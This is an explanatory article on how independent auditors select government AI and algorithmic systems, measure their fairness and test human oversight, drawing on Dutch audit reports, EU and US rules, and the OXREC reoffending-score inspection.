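# Independent audits of government AI systems: choosing systems, measuring fairness and testing human oversight

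## What an audit of a government AI system examines

In an audit of a government AI system, someone who neither built nor runs the system uses evidence to assess it against stated criteria. Public agencies use AI systems and simpler statistical scores to flag benefit claims that may be fraudulent, rate how likely an offender is to reoffend, and match faces in photographs with names. Errors in such high-risk systems can seriously affect a person's rights, liberty, income or safety. An official is usually supposed to check the result before the agency acts on it, so an auditor examines the software, the official and what they produce together.

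### The software, the official and the two together

When someone applies for housing benefit, for example, a model might compare the application with past ones and score it. If the score is above a threshold, the agency's software holds back the payment, flags the claim and puts it in an official's queue. The official opens the file, sees the flag and perhaps a reason for it, may ask for a bank statement, and then pays or refuses the claim.

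An auditor can test the software alone by running it on claims whose true status is known and counting the mistakes. To test the official, the auditor provides files with known right answers, some of them wrongly flagged, and records which errors the official corrects. To test the two together, the auditor follows claims from application to final decision and counts the honest people who lose money and the fraudulent claims that the agency pays.

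A system can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Officials can make an accurate model's results worse by overruling it in the wrong cases, or keep a crude model fairly harmless by checking its output carefully. They can also fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. A flag can cause harm before any official acts. If the claimant waits six weeks for the rent money because the flagged file sat in a queue, even a perfect reviewer could not prevent the delay.

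### Who audits, and what independence requires

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compares audit schemes in fields such as finance, environmental protection and health care, and sets out the usual three types of audit. In a first-party audit, an organisation checks its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone the customer hires does the checking, typically to see whether a supplier has kept to a contract. In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent body does it. These categories blur a little in government. When an agency hires a consultancy to check software it has bought, the work is a second-party audit of the vendor but close to a first-party audit of the agency's own use of the software.

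Several kinds of public institution, known as oversight bodies, have a mandate to examine other public bodies. National audit offices, such as the Netherlands Court of Audit, examine how ministries spend money and run programmes, and report to parliament. Inspectorates supervise a single field, such as prisons and probation, and know its daily work. Data protection authorities enforce privacy law. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) empowers them to carry out audits and demand access to data and premises. Agencies also commission audits from universities and consultancies, whose freedom depends on their contracts.

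In the Mexico Declaration of 2007, the international association of national audit offices set out its conditions for independence. They include discretion over what to audit, unrestricted access to information, and freedom to decide what a report contains and when to publish it, all of which matter for AI systems.

An agency that chooses which of its systems is audited can offer its best one. If the auditor chooses instead, it still needs a way to select systems. Raji and colleagues found that public inspections tend to start from a complaint or a rule of thumb about risk, because inspectors lack the capacity to visit everyone. This is a sensible way to find bad systems but a poor way to learn how common they are. The Netherlands Court of Audit faced this difficulty when it picked nine algorithms to examine.

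An auditor needs records of individual cases and their outcomes as well as code, because error rates cannot be calculated without them. The code itself may be unavailable because a vendor owns it. In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set the rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. OMB tells agencies that cannot see a vendor's code, model or data to send queries to the service and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor test data and obtain the results. An outside auditor can use the same methods, although a vendor that runs the test itself sees the test data. In the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act of 2024, lets authorities that protect fundamental rights request documents from the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Where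 necessary, that regulator must request the documents from the system's provider or from the agency that uses it.

Whoever controls publication can undermine an otherwise competent audit. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, which sells automated assessments of job candidates and hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product. HireVue managed the release of the results, and conflicting accounts of the findings followed.

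Most of what agencies now produce is self-assessment, often called an impact assessment. Raji and colleagues describe an audit as a comparison of a product's actual behaviour with clearly stated expectations, whereas an impact assessment is more open-ended and includes the trade-offs behind a decision to use the system. Staff who know the system can do this before launch, when the design is still easier to change, and no outside auditor can replace that work. But they report to the people who want the system to go live. OMB's rules partly address this by requiring an impact assessment to include comments from an independent reviewer "within the agency who has not been involved in the development". That reviewer still works for the organisation that runs the system, so the review falls short of an audit.

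### Error rates, precision and calibration

Even an auditor with full access has to decide what to measure. Raji and colleagues recall that the US standards institute NIST tested commercial face recognition for years without comparing demographic groups. It therefore missed that Asian and African American people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified. An outside project, the Gender Shades audit, raised the issue first.

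An auditor who decides to compare groups must also choose which comparison to make. Suppose a fraud-detection system screens two groups of 1,000 benefit claimants each. Group A contains 100 fraudsters and group B contains 50. In both groups, the system flags 80% of the fraudsters and 10% of the honest people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 100 | 50 |
| Honest people | 900 | 950 |
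| Fraudsters flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Honest people flagged | 90 | 95 |
| All people flagged | 170 | 135 |
| False negative rate (fraudsters missed) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate (honest people flagged) | 10% | 10% |
| Precision (flags that are correct) | 47% | 30% |

The false negative rate is the share of people with the condition the system looks for, in this case fraud, whom it misses. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. Both rates are the same for the two groups. Precision, the share of flagged people who are fraudsters, is 80 out of 170 in group A and 40 out of 135 in group B, so a flag on someone in group B is wrong 70% of the time.

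The gap comes from the base rates, meaning how common fraud is in each group. In both groups, a fraudster is eight times as likely as an honest person to be flagged (80% against 10%). Group A has nine honest people for every fraudster, so the odds that a flag is correct are 8 to 9. Group B has nineteen honest people for every fraudster, so the odds are 8 to 19.

An auditor might ask the agency to equalise precision instead. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), wrote down the identity that governs the result:

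false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have different base rates, but the system has the same precision and false negative rate in both, its false positive rates must differ. In the example, suppose the agency adjusts the system so that it still catches 40 fraudsters in group B but matches group A's precision of 47%. It can then flag only 45 honest people in group B, or 4.7% of the honest people in that group. Honest people in group A still have a 10% chance of being flagged, which is more than twice as high.

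Chouldechova wrote after a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants had received a high-risk label nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company that developed COMPAS replied that a high-risk label was about equally likely to be correct for either group. Both statements could be true of the same data. Some conflict of this kind was unavoidable because recorded reoffending rates differed between the groups.

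Many systems produce a probability and leave the agency to set the threshold. These systems are usually required to be calibrated: in each group, about 20% of the people who receive a score of 20% should turn out to have committed fraud. Two other fairness conditions are that fraudsters have the same average score in both groups, and that honest people do too. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proves that a calibrated score can meet both conditions only if fraud is equally common in the two groups or prediction is perfect.

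The numbers above are enough to see why. In a calibrated system, the scores in a group add up to the number of fraudsters in it. Suppose fraudsters have an average score of x and honest people an average score of y in both groups. Then 100x + 900y = 100 in group A, and 50x + 950y = 50 in group B. Dividing the first equation by 100 and the second by 50 gives x + 9y = 1 and x + 19y = 1. Both can hold only if y is 0 and x is 1, so every honest person would need a score of zero and every fraudster a score of one. The three researchers also showed that even approximately meeting all the conditions at once requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, so a better choice of threshold does not help.

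An auditor therefore has to state which measure is in use and why, preferably before seeing the results, because the choice determines whether the system passes. That choice should depend on what a flag does to people. If a flag stops a payment, the false positive rate matters most, because it is the chance that an honest claimant loses the money. If officials treat a flag as evidence, precision matters, because an official who is equally suspicious of everyone flagged will be wrong more often about group B. If the check itself is a burden, with home visits or months of paperwork, the difference in the share of people flagged (17% in group A, 13.5% in group B) is a demographic disparity worth reporting whatever the checks find. All these figures assume that someone knows who committed fraud. In practice, an agency usually knows only about the claims it investigated, a problem called selective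 labels that recurs in the British checks on Universal Credit.

The same arithmetic applies to the officials who review the flags. Suppose they review the 170 flags in group A and clear 60 of the 90 honest people, but also 20 of the 80 fraudsters. Their override rate, the share of outputs that they reject or change, is 80 out of 170, or 47%. For the software and the officials together, the false positive rate drops from 10% to 3.3% and the false negative rate doubles to 40%. If the officials had instead cleared 80 files at random, the override rate would still be 47%, but they would have cleared about 42 honest people and 38 fraudsters, and the remaining flags would be no more reliable than the original ones. An agency can calculate the override rate from its logs, but distinguishing between these two cases requires knowing which overrides were right.

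### What the law means by human oversight

The quality of the official's check matters under European law. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, a briefing by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists the three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. A benefits office can rarely rely on contract or consent, so it usually needs either a specific law that permits the automated decision or a human decision.

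An agency could try to get around the word "solely" by employing a clerk to click "approve". European data protection authorities ruled that out in their 2018 guidelines, which require that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision and actually consider the relevant data. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on that score.

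*Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) was the response of the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, to the finance ministry's questions about software that selects tax returns and benefit applications for checks. The Dutch government later told parliament in a letter that the advice's central conclusion was that automated risk selection needs no specific law, provided that any consequences for the person follow only after meaningful human intervention. The tax administration, the Belastingdienst, reported that the authority had three serious concerns about its selection tools, including that human intervention after selection was not always meaningful, or that the administration had not yet been able to demonstrate that it was. In August 2025 a board member of the authority, Mur (2025), set out conditions for risk selection that cover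 the software as well as the official. They include an investigation of possible discrimination, periodic checks for it afterwards, and no significant effect on the person before a meaningful human review.

The Dutch data protection authority published general guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025, after a public consultation. The draft, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on existing guidelines, scientific literature, some court decisions and staff experience. The final guidance has four parts, covering people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), assessors must consider all relevant factors, not only those the algorithm used. For the housing benefit claim, an auditor could ask whether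 the official may pay against the system's advice, whether the screen shows the underlying documents or only a score, how many minutes each file gets, and who would notice if the official never disagreed with the system. Human oversight is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information, time and ability to change a wrong result, and does so in practice.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. An auditor can verify much of this by inspecting the product and its manual, including whether the interface lets an official disregard a score. To find out whether officials ever do so when the score is wrong, the auditor has to examine how the office uses the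 system.

Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The rules for most high-risk government uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them in July, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include deciding on public benefits and assessing the risk of reoffending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already in service before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits agency that launches a fraud model today and does not significantly change its design has until then to comply with Article 14, though the GDPR applies in the meantime. The amendment that postponed the rules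 also lets agencies that use AI, as well as the companies that supply it, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and only where strictly necessary.

Under current US federal rules, OMB treats an AI use as high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It presumes that fraud detection in government services, recidivism assessments and biometric identification of suspects are high-impact. For high-impact uses, agencies must test before deployment, assess impacts, monitor performance, train operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals and collect feedback. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces this approach through both the Biden and Trump administrations to a decade of advocacy by civil society, academics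 and industry.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or switch the systems off. FedScoop questioned 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that compliance varied. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, NASA had not finished the independent review of its only such use, and the Department of Homeland Security had posted no update. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy had moved some systems out of the high-impact class, which ended the obligations for those systems. Those changes may well have been correct, since the systems were a records manager and two office assistants. But the agency that runs a system decides whether it is high-impact, and outsiders see only a published summary of its reasons.

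Human review has become the main argument for such exemptions, although OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. In August 2026 the director of the federal personnel office advised agencies that using AI to screen résumés or recommend rejecting applicants is typically not high-impact if an official independently reviews the record and decides on that basis. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) that a tool can heavily influence an outcome and still be exempt from the safeguards.

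The memo is stricter than that criticism suggests. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) classes a use as high-impact, whatever the written procedure, if officials "in practice ratify AI outputs" without independently reviewing the record. The exemption also requires that the official would have reached the same result from the source documents themselves. A signature in the file cannot establish this, so an auditor would have to give comparable files to officials with and without the AI's summary and compare their decisions. OMB's rules don't require the agency to run such a test on a system it has already classed as low-impact.

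## How the Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine algorithms to audit

An auditor can only choose among systems it knows about. When the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) began to examine algorithms in early 2020, almost every ministry said it had no complete list of its algorithms. Over the next four years, the Court collected a first list, wrote an audit framework, used it to audit nine algorithms, and surveyed 70 organisations about their use of AI. It found the systems differently each time, which limits what the results can show about the rest of the government.

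### The first list and the audit framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit compiled its first list from a questionnaire for *Understanding algorithms* (2021). It asked ministries to name algorithms that predict something or prescribe an action, and that substantially affect what the government does or decides about particular people and businesses. The form had room for ten algorithms, but the Court meant that number only as a guide. The ministries named 86 algorithms, about a third of which made decisions automatically.

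The ministries decided what to report. They had no common definition of an algorithm and interpreted the question in different ways. The Court did not check whether their lists were complete. Several ministries said the exercise was their first step towards a realistic picture of their use of algorithms.

One finding from 2021 shows the risk of relying on such a list. The Court concluded that the only algorithms making automated decisions did simple administrative work and had no substantial impact on private citizens. A year later it audited four algorithms that approve straightforward applications without an official and that, in its own words, directly affect the public. They handle rent allowance, state pensions, medical fitness to drive and Covid support for businesses. The 2021 conclusion is hard to reconcile with what the auditors saw in these systems. The ministries may have left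 them off the list or thought of them as simple administration.

The Court also wanted a standard to audit against. It found no practical tool that covered every aspect of an algorithm, so it assembled one from existing rules, including the GDPR, the government's information security standards and COBIT, a framework for managing IT. The questions fall into four areas:

- **Governance:** whether the algorithm has a clear purpose, who is responsible for it, and what the agency has agreed with any outside supplier.
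- **Model and data:** whether the data suit the task, whether the agency guards against bias, and whether it monitors the output.
- **Privacy:** whether the agency has a legal basis for using the data and collects no more than it needs.
- **IT controls:** who can open or change the algorithm, and whether the agency keeps logs and back-ups.

Ethics is a fifth perspective, but the Court worked it into the other four and did not score it separately.

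The auditors tried the framework on three algorithms: a decision tree that recommends which applications need extra checks, a system that detects unusual objects for inspectors, and a face recognition system that controls access to a building or site. In one case, the agency had not stored the data, to comply with privacy law, so the auditors had nothing to examine after the algorithm had run and could not establish whether it met the ethical principles. In another, the agency had designed the algorithm to flag a problem with an application without giving the reason, so that officials would make their own checks. Withholding the reason may reduce automation bias, but only a comparison of officials who are given the reason with officials who are not could show whether it does.

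### How the Court chose the nine

The Algemene Rekenkamer published its audit of nine algorithms, *Algoritmes getoetst*, in May 2022. The auditors started from the 2021 list and added systems they found through the research institute TNO, the National Ombudsman, the national human rights institute, press reports and colleagues who audit the ministries every year.

The auditors then applied five criteria. They looked for algorithms with a large effect on citizens or businesses, and for those they thought were most likely to be used irresponsibly. They spread their choice across policy domains, such as social security and public safety, and across types of technology, from decision trees to image recognition. Each algorithm also had to be in current use, which ruled out pilots and discontinued systems.

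| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Met the basic requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office (CBR) | Helps assess medical fitness to drive | Yes |
| Fine collection agency (CJIB) | Matches number plates to names and addresses for traffic fines | Yes |
| Benefits intelligence agency (Inlichtingenbureau) | Sends municipalities signals for checks on welfare payments | Yes |
| Benefits office (Toeslagen) | Helps assess applications for rent allowance | No, mainly IT controls |
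| Netherlands Enterprise Agency (RVO) | Rates the risk of applications for Covid support | No, mainly IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank (SVB) | Helps assess applications for state pensions | No, mainly IT controls |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No, on several counts |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of a foreign national | No, on several counts |
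| Identity data office (RvIG) | Checks the quality of passport photographs | No, on several counts |

The first two criteria, how much harm a failure would do and how likely a failure is, are the usual parts of a risk score. The rent allowance rules are an obvious choice on the first criterion because they belong to a system that calculates four benefits, worth €15.8 billion a year to 5.7 million households according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. Likelihood is harder to judge before an audit, and the Court relied on its auditors' expectations for it.

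The auditors first picked two other systems but dropped them because neither was in use. One was a model that the benefits office used from 2013 to 2020 to decide which applications officials should check by hand. The Dutch data protection authority had found that its use of nationality was discriminatory. The other was a pilot for detecting misuse of personal care budgets. Requiring current use makes sense because auditors can examine only a few systems, and those in use can still harm people. But it also excludes some systems that the government stopped because they went badly, so the results do not show how Dutch algorithms have performed over the years.

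Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements and six did not. The Court wrote that these results support no general conclusions about processes, organisations or the government as a whole, because its auditors had looked for risky systems.

### What a pass meant

The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it limited every risk in the framework and to support the explanation with documents. At least two auditors then rated each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, using the documents, the interviews and their observations during them. If a control was ineffective, they treated the remaining risk as high unless the context or another measure reduced it. A high remaining risk on a single important element was enough to fail an algorithm. The organisations could comment on the draft and send more evidence.

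The Court checked whether the agencies had controls for error rates and bias. It did not calculate false positive or false negative rates itself, or compare outcomes between groups of people. Most agencies had no controls for bias, so the Court could not rule out systematic disadvantage for some groups. It recommended that agencies compare outcomes between groups themselves.

Passing or failing the audit is therefore not evidence of how often an algorithm's decisions were wrong. The fine collection agency passed partly because it had a service agreement with the vehicle registration authority and regularly monitored availability, performance and disruptions. These are good reasons to expect accurate addresses, but the audit team did not count the fines that went to the wrong person. The Social Insurance Bank failed mainly because it could not show that only the right employees had access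 to the algorithm and its data, though every pension it calculated may have been correct.

The missing measurement mattered more in two of the other cases. The Enterprise Agency used its experience with earlier applications to improve its Covid support model, but had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. The Court noted that it was therefore unclear whether the agency was approving and rejecting the right applications. The identity data office had outsourced its photo checker under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm, and did not know which features the software used. If the software rejected photographs of people of one nationality more often, the office might never notice. An auditor could test for this by submitting photographs that all meet the official standard and comparing rejection rates across groups.

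The Covid scheme was also the only case in which the Court described the work of officials in detail. The model approved low-risk applications automatically, and the money arrived within five days. High-risk applications went to an official, with notes on what to check, such as missing or contradictory information. Only an official could reject an application. The Court established this from interviews and process documents, which are adequate evidence of the procedure but not of how often officials cleared a business that the model had wrongly flagged. No one reviewed the automatic approvals before payment, so human review could not catch fraud that the model missed.

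The Court and the audit offices of Finland, Germany, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint white paper on auditing machine learning, first published in 2020. It describes tests that go further than checking controls, in which auditors run the model themselves and compare its errors between groups. According to the paper, these tests require staff with data science skills. They also require time and access to individual records. Checking controls is quicker, which helps to explain how one team could cover nine very different systems.

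The government again relied on the agencies in its response. The state secretary for digitisation asked information and privacy officers in the departments whether the six algorithms could responsibly stay in use while the agencies fixed the shortcomings, and was satisfied with their assurances. Several of the organisations rejected some or all of the Court's conclusions. The Court called the replies from the police and the migration directorate worrying.

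### What the agencies reported in 2024

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 organisations to list every AI system they were using or had tried in the previous five years, apart from military and national security systems. All 70 replied. They reported 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended. The status of the other five was unknown.

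Only 22 of the 433 systems, or 5%, were in the government's public algorithm register. But agencies did not have to register every system, and most of the 433 were experiments or had ended. Even if all 22 were in use, the register would have contained just 18% of the systems in use. Government policy gave agencies until the end of 2025 to publish all systems with a significant impact.

The Court also asked whether the agencies had weighed each system's opportunities against its risks. Of the 287 systems in use or under trial, the agencies had done so for 132, had not done so for 81, and did not know whether they had for the other 74. The common summary that more than half the systems had no risk assessment therefore counts the 74 unknown cases as unassessed. An auditor would want to follow up both the unassessed systems and the unknown ones. For 35% of the systems in use, the agencies also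 did not know whether the system was meeting expectations.

The agencies then rated their own systems under the categories of the EU's AI Act. They rated 155 as minimal risk, 60 as limited risk and 30 as high risk, and could not classify 42. The Court pointed out that agencies have an incentive to choose a lower category, because the Act imposes strict legal duties on high-risk systems and none on minimal-risk ones. It did not check any of the ratings, so it is not known how many agencies, if any, rated their systems too low.

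An audit office that draws its sample from such a list cannot select a system that an agency has not reported. If the agency has rated a dangerous system as minimal risk, an office that selects by risk may have almost no chance of choosing it. Agencies can also omit or misrate systems by honest mistake. One organisation told the Court that suppliers increasingly build AI into ordinary software, so a buyer may acquire it without knowing.

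The definition of AI also affects which systems an office audits. In 2024 the Court followed the AI Act and counted as AI only systems that derive their instructions from data. Several of the nine algorithms from 2022, including the decision trees for rent allowance and pensions, follow rules that people wrote, so they would not belong on a list of AI systems. An office that chooses audits only from such lists could miss software that decides who gets rent allowance. The definition of AI later became an issue for the Dutch probation service's reoffending scores too.

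Other governments also depend on what agencies report. In the United States, federal agencies publish an annual inventory of their AI uses and decide for themselves which uses are high-impact. The combined inventory listed just over 2,100 uses in January 2025. In the United Kingdom, central departments publish records under an algorithmic transparency standard, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 in January 2025. These counts are a poor measure of how much more AI the US government uses, because the two lists have different rules about what belongs on them and British departments had been slow to publish.

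### From a risk-based sample to a general estimate

The Court's warning about general conclusions applies to the way it picked its nine algorithms. Auditors can select systems by risk and still make an estimate for the whole government if they sort all known systems into risk groups, which statisticians call strata, and draw at random within each group. They take more systems from the groups they consider riskiest.

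Suppose an audit office has a list of 400 systems and can audit 20 of them. It rates 40 systems as high risk, 120 as medium and 240 as low. It audits 12 high-risk, 4 medium-risk and 4 low-risk systems, and finds serious defects in 6, 1 and 1 of them, respectively.

| | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems on the list | 40 | 120 | 240 | 400 |
| Audits | 12 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
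| Inclusion probability | 30% | 3.3% | 1.7% | |
| Audits that found defects | 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Systems that each audit represents | 3.3 | 30 | 60 | |
| Estimated defective systems | 20 | 30 | 60 | 110 |

The auditors found defects in 8 of 20 systems, or 40%. This is too high as an estimate for the whole government because more than half the audits went to the riskiest tenth of the list. The office corrects for this by weighting each result by the number of systems it represents, which is 1 divided by the inclusion probability. The single defective low-risk system represents 60 systems, including itself. The weighted total is 110 defective systems out of 400, or 27.5%.

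Wrong risk ratings make this estimate less precise, but they don't bias it. If agencies have passed off dangerous systems as low risk, a random draw from the low-risk group will, on average, include those systems in proportion to their share of the group.

The estimate is already very imprecise. Its standard error is about 17 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from a few per cent to more than half. Most of that uncertainty comes from the four low-risk audits. If the one defective system among them had been sound, the estimate would have been 12.5% instead of 27.5%.

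Even if four randomly chosen low-risk systems had all passed their audits, the office could have said with the usual 95% confidence only that no more than 53% of the low-risk group was defective. That limit is more than 120 systems, too many to call the group safe. If 53% were defective, the chance of drawing four sound systems in a row would still be about 5% (0.47⁴). To lower the limit to 10%, the office would need nearly 30 low-risk audits without a single defect, more than its whole budget allowed.

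The Court could not have weighted its own results this way, because its auditors picked each algorithm deliberately and the other algorithms had no known chance of selection. An audit office can still choose some systems deliberately if it then draws others at random from the rest. For example, it can decide in advance to audit the rent allowance system and give that result a weight of one, since the system represents only itself.

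### Finding systems that are on no list

Weighting cannot correct for systems missing from the list. The 27.5% applies only to the 400 systems the office knows about, and agencies may well be worse at running the ones they failed to report.

Procurement records are one way to look for these. Contracts, invoices and software licences show what an agency has paid for, whether or not it thinks of the product as AI. In the Dutch survey, agencies had bought 83 of the 287 current systems from outside and developed another 57 with others. But they had built 115 entirely by themselves, and these might not appear in procurement records. To find such systems, an auditor could check the records that the GDPR requires organisations to keep of how they process personal data.

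A second list also helps to estimate how many systems are still missing. Suppose a separate search of procurement records finds 50 systems, and 40 of them are already on the list of 400. That suggests the list contains about 80% of all systems, for a total of about 500. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking and releasing some animals and seeing how many they catch again. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a system more or less likely to be on the other. In practice, a large and well-documented system is likely to be on both, so the true total is probably higher than 500.

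Complaints can reveal uses that neither list would contain. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), which supervises the police, prisons and migration services, asked organisations in its field about their algorithms and is using the answers to plan inspections. According to its *Werkprogramma 2026*, it also follows press reports, data and other bodies' research, and talks regularly to the agencies. The inspectorate also supervises private debt collectors, whose systems no government register would list. In 2025 it opened a contact point where people can report abuses by these collectors. During the year it received indications that some were using AI to write to debtors, so in 2026 it is checking whether they do so lawfully.

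However, people can complain only about what they notice. A claimant whose rent allowance arrives six weeks late may blame a slow office and never learn that a model flagged the application. An audit office that finds systems through complaints should group those systems separately when it calculates its estimate, because complaints are more likely to reveal systems that fail visibly.

### How many audits to leave to chance

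There is a good case for spending every audit on known high risks. In the example, half the audited high-risk systems had defects, so 20 audits in that group would have found about ten defective systems, compared with eight for the mixed sample. The difference in harm could be much greater, because a defect in a fraud model can stop the money someone needs for rent, while a defect in software that transcribes meetings is mostly a nuisance. Parliament can also act on ten named systems, but it can do little with an estimate that might be wrong by 30 percentage points.

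That argument depends on the ratings. If the estimate in the example is roughly right, 60 of the 110 defective systems are in the low-risk group, and an office that never audits that group will find none of them. It will also never learn whether the group contains systems that affect people's income or liberty and should have had a high rating. Agencies would also notice that a low rating, which already spares them the strict duties of the AI Act, would spare them audits as well. Four random audits among 240 systems would hardly change that, since an underrated system would have less than a 2% chance of being audited.

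To check whether a low rating is plausible, an auditor may only need to read the documentation, ask a few of the officials who use the system what they do with its output, and see who is affected. If an audit office did this for 30 randomly chosen low-risk systems and found every rating justified, it could say with 95% confidence that no more than about 10% of low-risk systems had the wrong rating. Any system with the wrong rating would move to the high-risk group and become a candidate for a full audit. This is probably the best use of random selection for an office that can manage only nine full audits, as the Court did in 2022. The office could use all nine to examine the greatest known risks and still have some protection against agencies that understate theirs.

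## The 2026 inspection of the Dutch probation service's reoffending scores

In its first audit of algorithms, the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) spent ten months of 2025 on a single service, probation. Its inspectors read program code, recalculated scores and asked officers how they used them. The Netherlands Court of Audit, by contrast, covered nine algorithms and mostly checked controls. The Inspectorate's report, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, came out in February 2026.

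The Dutch probation service consists of three organisations that advise prosecutors, courts and prisons about suspects and offenders. A probation officer interviews the person, works through nine areas of life such as housing, money and addiction, and estimates the risk of a new offence. The officer then recommends conditions to reduce that risk, such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. Prosecutors can use the advice when they demand a sentence, and judges can use it when they consider prison or early release. Since 2018, officers have also had to score people with OXREC, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. They did so about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

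### How the inspectors narrowed seven algorithms to four

The probation service told the inspectors that it used seven algorithms. MATCHTOOL finds suitable places for people to do community service, and IFZO matches people with providers of forensic care. SCIL is a list of 14 questions that screens for a mild intellectual disability, so that officers know when to keep their questions short and concrete. The other four estimate the risk of reoffending. Officers use OXREC for everyone, and STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007 for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences.

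The Inspectorate examined the four risk scores because officers have to use them, explicitly weigh the results and pass them on to the courts. It found references to OXREC in 97 published judgments. This approach selects algorithms by potential harm, much as the Court of Audit's first criterion does. It has the same weakness, because the service itself supplied the list of algorithms and the inspectors did not test the three they set aside. If SCIL, one of those three, misses a suspect's disability, he may face questions he doesn't understand.

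The three scores for sexual offences fared better than OXREC. The inspectors found no programming errors in the individual scores, but the software does not calculate the combined score that the manuals prescribe. Only STATIC-99R had been validated on Dutch data, which dated from 1995 to 2002, and that study did not check calibration. The labels are also easy to misread, because "high" starts at a 19.6% chance of reoffending on STATIC-99R, according to its developers, but at 30% for violent offences and 50% for offences in general on OXREC.

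### How OXREC calculates a risk

Researchers at Oxford University developed OXREC in 2016 from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. The Dutch version uses thirteen characteristics: sex, age, time in prison, a current violent offence, an earlier violent offence, marital status, education, work, income, a score for the person's neighbourhood, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. Each answer raises or lowers the person's total by a fixed number, called a parameter. In the calculation for violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364.

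The researchers estimated the parameters with Cox regression, a method that the statistician David Cox devised in the 1970s to study how long patients survive. In a Cox model, each parameter is the logarithm of a multiplier. Drug misuse multiplies the rate of violent reoffending by e^0.4117, or about 1.5, and being a woman multiplies it by about 0.26. The standard formula for the probability is:

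probability of reoffending = 1 − S^(e^total)

Here S is the share of people with a total of zero who do not reoffend within the period. If S is 70%, a person with a total of zero has a 30% chance of reoffending. For someone who misuses drugs but is otherwise the same, the chance is 1 − 0.7^1.51, or about 42%. The Dutch version then scales everyone's probability down, because the original numbers were too high for the Netherlands.

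OXREC gives separate probabilities for any new offence and for a violent one, within one year and within two. It also assigns a category to each kind of reoffending:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new offence | Below 30% | 30% to 50% | Above 50% |
| Violent offence | Below 10% | 10% to 30% | Above 30% |

An officer might see a 36% chance of any new offence within two years, labelled medium, and a 7% chance of a violent one, labelled low.

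### Errors in the code

The developers had published OXREC's formulas and parameters, so the inspectors could compare them with the service's code. They found three errors, and the version history showed that all three dated from the launch in 2018.

The most serious error was that the service's software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners, which made scores too low for prisoners and too high for other people. The software also treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner. Finally, it used 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the parameter for drug misuse when calculating general reoffending. That lowers the multiplier from 1.77 to 1.67, which would turn a correct probability of 40% into about 38%.

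Two of these errors cancelled each other out for people with short prison terms. The software wrongly classed them as non-prisoners, but because the formulas were swapped, it still gave them the correct one, for prisoners. Correcting only the swap would have given them the wrong formula. The Inspectorate recommended that the service verify the software again after every change.

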